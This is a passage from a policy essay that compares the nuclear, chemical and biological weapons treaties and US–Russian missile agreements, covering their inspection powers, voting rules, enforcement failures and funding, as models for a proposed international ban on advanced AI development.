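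The treaty protects legal sovereignty better than the MIRI draft in two other ways. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every current member of the IAEA's Board, and even then it binds only the countries that ratify it. A country can leave on three months' notice, without surrendering anything it has built, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

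### An agency with its own statute

The IAEA is legally separate from the treaty, and a country can belong to one without the other. The Statute of the IAEA requires it to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The agency may own plants and store nuclear material, a remnant of the ideas behind the Baruch Plan, but members decide whether to hand any material over.

A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Each year the outgoing Board names the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced country from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference, in which every member country has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Twenty of those 22 cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. The technological leaders, which need not have nuclear weapons, can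 therefore stay on the Board for as long as they keep their lead, while most other countries take turns.

Each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board has one vote, and none has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but most other decisions, including whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, need only a simple majority. This arrangement pools sovereignty, since the other members can outvote the United States or China.

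The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and can give the Director General orders. The Director General has no emergency power to tighten the rules, unlike the head of the technical body in the MIRI draft. Inspectors must not take instructions from any government.

Members also control the IAEA's money. Its regular operating budget is about €436 million, according to the IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, and about €172 million of the 2026 regular budget goes to safeguards. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. A member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote, but the IAEA cannot force it to pay.

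If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board tells the country to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the country doesn't, the Board can cut off the Agency's help and ask for the return of materials that the Agency or its members supplied. The General Conference can also suspend the country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every country. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

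### Where a country can refuse

A non-nuclear state that joins the treaty must negotiate a safeguards agreement with the Agency and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting talks. Until the agreement is in force, inspectors have no right under the treaty to enter, so a government can delay them by not finishing the negotiations.

Next, the country declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check this first report. From then on they work much like auditors. Each plant records what it receives, produces, ships and loses, so the stock it should hold is:

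*expected stock = opening stock + receipts + production − shipments − recorded losses*

Inspectors compare the amount of material a plant should have with the amount they measure. A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 70 kg should have 180 kg. If the inspectors measure only 176 kg, somebody must explain the missing 4 kg. The gap might be due to theft or measurement error, and in large plants it is hard to tell which. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1 per cent amounts to 8 kg, about as much as the Agency thinks necessary for a first bomb.

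Inspectors check these accounts on routine visits. The Agency chooses the inspectors after consulting the country, whose officials may accompany them but must not delay them. The inspectors can discover that material is missing from a declared plant, but they might never go near a secret one, because they normally visit only places agreed in advance.

Special inspections are meant to fill that gap. If the Agency finds a country's information inadequate, it can ask to see other places. They must first consult, and the country must consent to any extra access. If it objects, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the country to open the site at once, even while a dispute continues. If the country then refuses, it breaks its safeguards agreement, but the inspectors still can't force their way in.

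The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information, for example about uranium mines and the manufacture of specialised equipment, and access to more places at short notice. It is a separate agreement, and a country breaks no rule by declining it. According to the IAEA, 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol. The Agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

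### North Korea refuses and then leaves

North Korea tested almost all of these limits. It joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). By then it had a working reactor at Yongbyon and had nearly finished a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

In May 1992 North Korea declared some plutonium, which it said came from a single round of processing in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July they had found that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste left over from the processing. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that North Korea might have had "grams or kilograms" more plutonium than it declared.

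Two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste could have settled the question. In September North Korea briefly let officials into one of them, a military-controlled building that seemed to have a single storey. Later information showed that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused to let the inspectors return, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency was using information from a third party. That information came from American intelligence, so North Korea had some reason to worry that a hostile state was guiding the inspectors. But the Agency's own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, and the safeguards agreement did not exempt military sites.

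On 9 February 1993 the Director General asked for a special inspection. The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February. North Korea still refused, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in violation and referred the case to the Security Council. The IAEA also offered to discuss how to protect military secrets at the two sites.

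In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply and asked the Director General to keep talking to it, according to a letter published by the United Nations (1993). The Council imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

The dispute grew worse in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of how long it had been there. The Board then suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the Agency. Former US President Jimmy Carter's visit to North Korea eased the crisis, and in October North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants, and the United States would arrange for two new power reactors. Inspectors watched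 the freeze for eight years, but North Korea never let them fully check its original declaration.

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium. The international consortium building the reactors stopped delivering the fuel oil promised in the deal. In December North Korea removed the Agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

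The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors later regained access, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. It has conducted six nuclear tests, according to HeadTopics' *IAEA reports North Korea expanding original Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, cited an estimate of a few dozen warheads, according to Newswav's *North Korea showing 'serious increase' in ability to make nuclear weapons*.

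The Agency now monitors North Korea from outside the country. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs from North Korean state media. By late October North Korea had finished the exterior of an extension to the original plant (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)). North Korea maintains that the Agency has no legal right to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, according to Tiền Phong's *Ảnh vệ tinh hé lộ Triều Tiên xây dựng cơ sở*. Sanctions have made North Korea's weapons expensive but have not persuaded it to give them up. Experts think it hopes to end the sanctions by winning recognition as a nuclear state, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment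 facility* (2026).

The inspectors did well at detection, finding the contradictions within about two months of starting work. The treaty failed wherever it depended on North Korea's cooperation or on the great powers agreeing to punish it. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal, so the case does not show that most members would cheat. But it kept its reactor and plutonium when it left, and the MIRI draft's rule on surrendering chips is meant to prevent that kind of exit.

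### Who agreed to stronger inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member under regular inspection, had been hiding a large nuclear weapons programme. Earlier inspections had concentrated on declared material and missed the programme. The Agency's powers then grew in two ways, which placed very different demands on member countries.

The first was a stricter reading of agreements already in force. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material, and it called on countries to submit the designs of new plants earlier. The agreements already allowed special inspections, so confirming this required no new signatures. A year later the Director General used the special inspections clause in North Korea's agreement against it. Still, a country that signed in the 1970s could fairly have expected the Agency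 to look less closely.

The second was new law, the Additional Protocol. The Board approved a model for it in 1997, and each country then had to decide whether to accept it. Nearly thirty years later, some still have not accepted it. The European Union calls such protocols "indispensable" and keeps urging the remaining countries to adopt them. Countries that export nuclear technology can press harder by making the protocol a condition of sale. A buyer that depends on them may then have little practical autonomy, though it keeps its legal right to refuse.

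The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could decide for all of them whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. Countries had accepted this procedure when they joined, and they could still leave. But the non-nuclear states lost a useful bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty expire if the five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons.

This history, especially the Board's power to interpret agreements, therefore gives some support to critics who expect a ban's powers to grow after a crisis. It is weaker evidence that nobody can stop such growth, because the largest addition to the inspectors' powers needed each country's consent, and dozens of countries withheld it.

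### What the five nuclear powers kept

The treaty requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states have made voluntary agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cover civilian sites that they choose and can later withdraw. Inspectors can show that a particular American or Chinese plant is peaceful, but they have no general right to check how much plutonium either country puts into weapons.

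The five have also kept their arsenals. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the United States and Russia owned about 90 per cent of them, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, which limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The five can argue that they promised only to negotiate, but after more than half a century other countries have good reason to think they are making little effort to do so.

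These complaints culminated at the treaty's Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. The treaty's 191 parties meet roughly every five years to try to agree on a statement by consensus. This time they failed for the third conference in a row, as the United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The final dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no agreement and did not submit the text for adoption.

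By then the draft was already weak. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The negotiators also dropped the first draft's principle that making the treaty permanent does not entitle the five to keep their weapons permanently. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said it was wrong for those states to assume that others would keep their promises regardless.

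Observers disagree about how much the five were to blame. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says a single regional issue prevented agreement, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, helps to reconcile these views by arguing that the quarrel over Iran stopped the agreement, but that the deletions had left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to whether the text passed.

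The five recognised nuclear powers did not get everything they wanted. Most countries defeated an American attempt to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the consensus rule gave Iran as much power to block a text as the United States. But deadlock suits the five better than the others, because they already have the weapons and, without an agreement, they have no new commitments to meet. A non-nuclear state can use the consensus rule to block a declaration, but not to make a nuclear power disarm.

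### An inspector without an army

Under the regime, one international body collects information about most of the world's nuclear material, and a Board votes on whether countries have kept their promises. States kept their armies, and states and companies kept their mines, reactors and enrichment plants. When the Board ruled against North Korea, the Security Council only asked the country to comply, and it was a deal with the United States that froze North Korea's plants. This is strong evidence that worldwide inspection doesn't need a world government, but much weaker evidence about whether inspection alone can stop a determined state.

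The regime's central inequality is that only some states may have nuclear weapons. The United States can be outvoted on the IAEA's Board, but this matters little because the Board has no say over the American arsenal. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would limit American and Chinese AI developers as tightly as everyone else's, but nobody could outvote their governments. A negotiator could combine the better feature of each, equal limits and a Board that can outvote any government. The great powers have never accepted that combination for nuclear weapons, though in 1968 it would have required them to give up bombs they already owned.

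## The chemical weapons ban and its inspectors

The great powers accepted equal limits on chemical weapons and a governing body that can outvote them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, forbids every party to make, keep or use these weapons. It has 193 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members that are not parties. The convention's inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites, so it is the closest working model for a worldwide ban on a technology that companies develop.

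The ban has removed real arsenals. The United States finished destroying the last remaining declared stockpile in 2023, as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association notes. But the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, both missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. In 2011 the parties had voted 101 to 1 to let them finish late with extra reporting requirements, and Iran cast the only vote against. Iran could fairly complain that powerful states had escaped a rule, but Libya received the same treatment, and all three countries had declared their weapons and opened them to inspectors.

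### How the ban reaches private industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Convention. According to the treaty text on the OPCW website, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling shells. Because the definition covers any toxic chemical, the ban also applies to newly invented poisons. A limit on the computation used to train AI wouldn't cover new methods that stay below it.

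Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to substances that industry makes in bulk. Plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must report their activities and admit inspectors, and so must many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections in 2024 and 200 in 2025, down from 241 each year before the pandemic. About two-thirds were at the plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. Thousands of plants are open to inspection, so most companies go years between visits.

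Changing the treaty's lists of chemicals is easier than changing the treaty itself. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a technical change, it takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days, and a two-thirds vote of the parties can then overrule the objection. In 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists by consensus. New basic duties need an amendment, which a single negative vote defeats. An AI ban could also make its technical limits easier to change than its basic duties, although 90 days might be too slow for limits on training.

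### One country, one vote

The OPCW has three parts. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every country has one vote, meets each year. The 41-member Executive Council supervises compliance between those meetings. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors.

The Conference tries to agree by consensus. If it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to decide a matter of substance. No country has a veto in either body, so the parties have pooled more authority than the United States and China would under the MIRI draft.

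The Conference elects the Council for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. Countries with large chemical industries usually get a seat, but Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it received 65 votes and needed 66. It ran again on 24 November 2026 and got 46 votes, while Poland got 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

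Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, objected that countries with the same military and political commitments now hold more than a third of the Council's seats (TASS, *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). He is right that this matters, because a bloc with 14 seats can defeat any decision of substance. The other 27 members are too few to pass one without it, though the bloc cannot pass anything by itself either.

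His deputy complained in TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* that any member can now demand a vote to reject a region's nominee. Russia's weakness in these elections is a disadvantage of pooling sovereignty that great powers rarely face. Russia can still vote in the Conference, just as the countries that preferred Poland and Estonia did.

### Inspections at short notice

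Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also allows a party to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including a military base. The accuser must explain its suspicion, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Director-General then sends a team and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

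The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them withhold their votes. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets either founder block an inspection alone.

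The accused state can still delay. Under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same US website, it may dispute the boundary of the site, first at the airport and then for up to three days at the site. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. An undeclared site could therefore have five days' warning before inspectors enter. Meanwhile the team can watch the exits and check vehicles, but it may not search people or their private cars. These limits may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because a production line doesn't fit in a car, but someone could carry a trained AI model past the inspectors on a few portable drives.

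Once the inspectors are inside, "managed access" lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may:

- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings at random
- limit laboratory tests to whether the listed chemicals, or their traces, are present
- in exceptional cases, admit only a single inspector to part of the site.

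In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides does not break the treaty, for example by lifting part of a cover. It may withhold access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. The inspectors report how much access they got, and the Council then judges whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. This compromise works well when a swab can reveal nerve agent and nothing else. It would be much harder to apply to AI, because the evidence might be on the same computers that the host is allowed to log off.

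### Why nobody has asked for one

By July 2025, 28 years after the treaty came into force, no party had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No party had requested the related procedure for investigating an alleged attack either. In the known disputes of 2026, parties used milder procedures. In March, France and other countries made a formal request for clarification, which gives the state in question ten days to answer, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

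One reason is that governments have found other ways to send inspectors. The OPCW has run special missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and Britain, usually because the country concerned invited it or the members had set up a mission for that crisis. A challenge is also risky for the accuser, which may have to reveal intelligence and may face a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent.

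The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018 without first requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question raised by the disarmament expert Paul Walker: why didn't Washington send inspectors if it knew so much about the sites? The Pentagon acknowledged that Syria probably still had some ability to attack its people with chemicals after the strikes.

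If governments did request an inspection, the team might struggle to arrive on time. By May 2025, 51 parties had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. An inspection power that looks strong in the treaty may be weak when nobody practises using it on a real suspect. It may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

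### American exceptions

The United States joined the Convention in 1997 and protected its sovereignty through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If a site's owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. For a challenge inspection, the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. The act also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests, and it forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad.

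The warrant rule fits the treaty, which requires a host to allow as much access as its constitutional rules on searches permit. The President's power conflicts with the treaty, which lets a government cover equipment during an inspection but not cancel the inspection. The ban on exporting samples is also a problem, because the OPCW relies on a network of approved laboratories in different countries. If only American laboratories can test American samples, other governments have to trust those laboratories' results.

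Nobody has requested a challenge inspection in the United States, so no President has had to choose between the act and the treaty over one. The exceptions still show how a powerful state can accept equal rules in a treaty and then loosen them in its own law. An AI ban could face the same problem if, for example, Congress let the President keep inspectors out of military data centres.

*Bond v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case, concerned how far the treaty applies to individuals. The Convention requires governments to apply its prohibitions to their own people, and the 1998 act made it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond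 under the chemical weapons law, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

All nine justices ruled in Bond's favour. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that American states normally punish local assaults, and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants a law implementing a treaty to take over that role. The other three thought the law did cover Bond but that Congress had no constitutional power to apply it to her. The majority left in place a 1920 ruling, *Missouri v. Holland*, which allows Congress to carry out a treaty with laws it could not otherwise pass.

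The ruling barely weakened the chemical weapons ban, since Pennsylvania could prosecute assaults itself. It should somewhat reassure people who fear that a treaty would give their government unlimited power over them. But it also shows that courts may read a vague law narrowly. A forbidden AI experiment on one person's computer might look just as local as Bond's revenge, so anyone drafting an AI ban would have to make its coverage of such cases explicit.

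### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. The parties unanimously gave him a second term in 2000, but two years later the United States accused him of mismanagement and set out to remove him. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors might have gone there while Washington was making its case for war.

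In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the Executive Council. It got 17 of the 28 votes it needed, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then turned to a special session of the Conference, which removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions don't count there, 48 of the 98 countries taking part were enough.

In July 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, found the dismissal unlawful. It awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not get his job back.

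This is the clearest case of a powerful state forcing the organisation to do what it wanted. The United States had no veto, but it paid more than a fifth of the budget, and most countries did not want to oppose it. Equal votes gave the Director-General little protection once those countries abstained. A treaty could better protect the head of an AI inspectorate by allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct and letting a tribunal rule on the dismissal before it takes effect.

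### The power to name attackers

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. The OPCW's mission in Syria could still establish that an attack had happened, but it had no mandate to say who did it. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain led a call for a special session of the Conference.

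On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those behind attacks in Syria. It also allowed the Director-General, if a country asks, to help find out who carried out an attack on its territory. The 82 countries were fewer than half the parties but 77 per cent of those voting yes or no.

Russia argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no such role and that the decision took over a Security Council task. In Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023), Russia's foreign ministry called the new team "illegitimate" and said Russia and several partners would keep withholding their share of its cost. Supporters of the decision replied that the Convention already requires the Conference to act to ensure compliance, and that it can hardly do so without knowing who broke the rules.

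The supporters have the better argument about the treaty's purpose, but Russia has a fair point about procedure. An amendment would have given Russia a chance to block the new power, which a decision of the Conference did not. Critics of an AI ban can reasonably cite this as a case where an organisation's powers grew over the objection of a great power.

The growth had limits, however. The team covers only Syria, and the Secretariat must wait for a request before investigating elsewhere. In October 2025, the Director-General, Fernando Arias, reminded the Council that his staff cannot open an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025).

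### Syria loses its vote

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed 1,400 people near Damascus, and promised to hand over all its chemical weapons. In an April 2020 report, the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). In July the organisation gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind the attacks and any remaining stocks. Arias said Syria met none of these obligations, and France proposed suspending Syria's rights (45eNord.ca's *Empoisonnement au Novitchok et attaques au sarin* (2020)).

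On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Syria still had to obey the treaty. No member had received this penalty before, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*.

Syria's envoy, Milad Atieh, called the decision "politicised" and said it encouraged terrorists to stage attacks and blame the government (Estado de Minas' *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia* (2021)). Syria also falsely insisted that it had surrendered its whole arsenal. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors search. They found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved,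 according to a UN official in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. These finds justify the members' refusal to accept Syria's declaration, though they don't prove who carried out each attack.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other countries sponsored (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). By then Syria had a new government and was cooperating, and in August it destroyed 42 munitions (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). So a majority suspended a member's rights against its will, but the suspension ended after five years. The penalty achieved little while Assad ruled, because losing Syria's vote in The Hague mattered less to him than keeping his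 weapons.

### Russia, Ukraine and the unpaid bill

Members might find it harder to suspend a great power. In December 2021 Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said that suspending Russia would mean the organisation's "final collapse", according to TASS's *Western countries may try to suspend Russia's OPCW rights*.

Evidence against Russia has since grown. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, with OPCW assistance, concluded that a Russian drone had dropped tear gas on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use in war. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigation was the first to connect the gas found in Ukraine to the Russian military. The OPCW's part was limited to confirming, through its approved laboratories, that the samples contained the gas.

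A group of 34 countries and the European Union then called for the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Russia rejects the accusation as baseless. It says that Ukraine uses banned chemicals and that Russia asked the OPCW in July 2025 for help with its own evidence (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). An independent finding would help test both sides' claims, but eight years after the attribution decision, the OPCW has not named anyone for the attacks in Ukraine.

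The most immediate threat to the inspectors in late 2026 was a shortage of money. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived by 23 November (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*). An expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* said the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution by October. If the United States paid nothing more before the Conference, its unpaid contribution made up about two-thirds of the gap.

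The other members can outvote the United States but can't make it pay its dues. As at the IAEA, a country keeps its vote until it falls two years behind on payments, and by then the OPCW may have had to cut much of its work. Dallafior had already used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December. The pause could delay the destruction of weapons in Syria, whose new government has asked for a timetable for completing it (Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*).

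## Arms treaties without a central authority

For decades Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear missiles and inspected each other, without creating an organisation that could outvote them or run out of money. Most of the world's governments have also banned biological weapons, without appointing anyone to check compliance. If either arrangement works well enough, a ban on superintelligence would not need an authority above states.

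### Two rivals inspect each other

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Americans destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviets 1,846 within three years, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Each side first declared its missile sites, 31 American and 133 Soviet, and the other had 90 days to inspect them all. Each could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Americans made 851 inspections of all types, and the Soviets and their successors made 540.

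Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Each side monitored the rest of the other's territory with satellites and other national technical means. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of its shelters for longer-range mobile missiles and bring the missiles outside, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group.

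A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, dealt with disputes and practical problems. The two delegations took turns chairing it, and neither could outvote the other. They didn't agree on its working rules until December 1988, by which time inspectors had made more than 200 visits. Two governments that want to start inspections quickly can therefore do so before building much of an institution.

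The inspection powers also shrank over time, a clear exception to the claim that such powers only grow. The yearly quota of inspections halved, and inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty had specified from the start, while the ban on the missiles continued.

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On up to ten of them, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would find at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time.

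The two sides also told each other whenever they moved or changed weapons covered by the treaty. In its first ten years they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

### How the missile treaties ended

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty's joint commission could not settle the dispute because both sides had to agree on any finding. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Inspections had ended 18 years earlier, but continuing them might not have helped, since they covered only sites connected with the old missiles.

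The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five-year gap between the accusation and the withdrawal is consistent with that claim.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia then refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own twice-yearly data, and in June it stopped sending notifications too. It could respond without any other country's approval, but it could not make Russia readmit the inspectors.

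Satellites were now the main check. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (January 2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number, which it did not consider a threat to American national security. National technical means alone could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

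In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Trump called for a better treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that month that no negotiations were under way.

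Countries outside both treaties made them harder to keep. American officials complained that China could build missiles that the INF Treaty barred the United States from building. When New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with "only one nuclear power" inappropriate, according to Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Last Cold War Treaty*. China refuses to join talks because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wants Britain and France included.

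### A ban that nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, and its support unit in Geneva has only a handful of staff. Governments have agreed to report on their laboratories each year, but many don't, and nobody verifies the reports. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

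The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly broke it. Its weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the plant. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

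The United States had renounced its own germ weapons in 1969 but could not prove that it had kept its word. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. A ban without inspections therefore protects cheats from exposure and leaves honest governments under suspicion.

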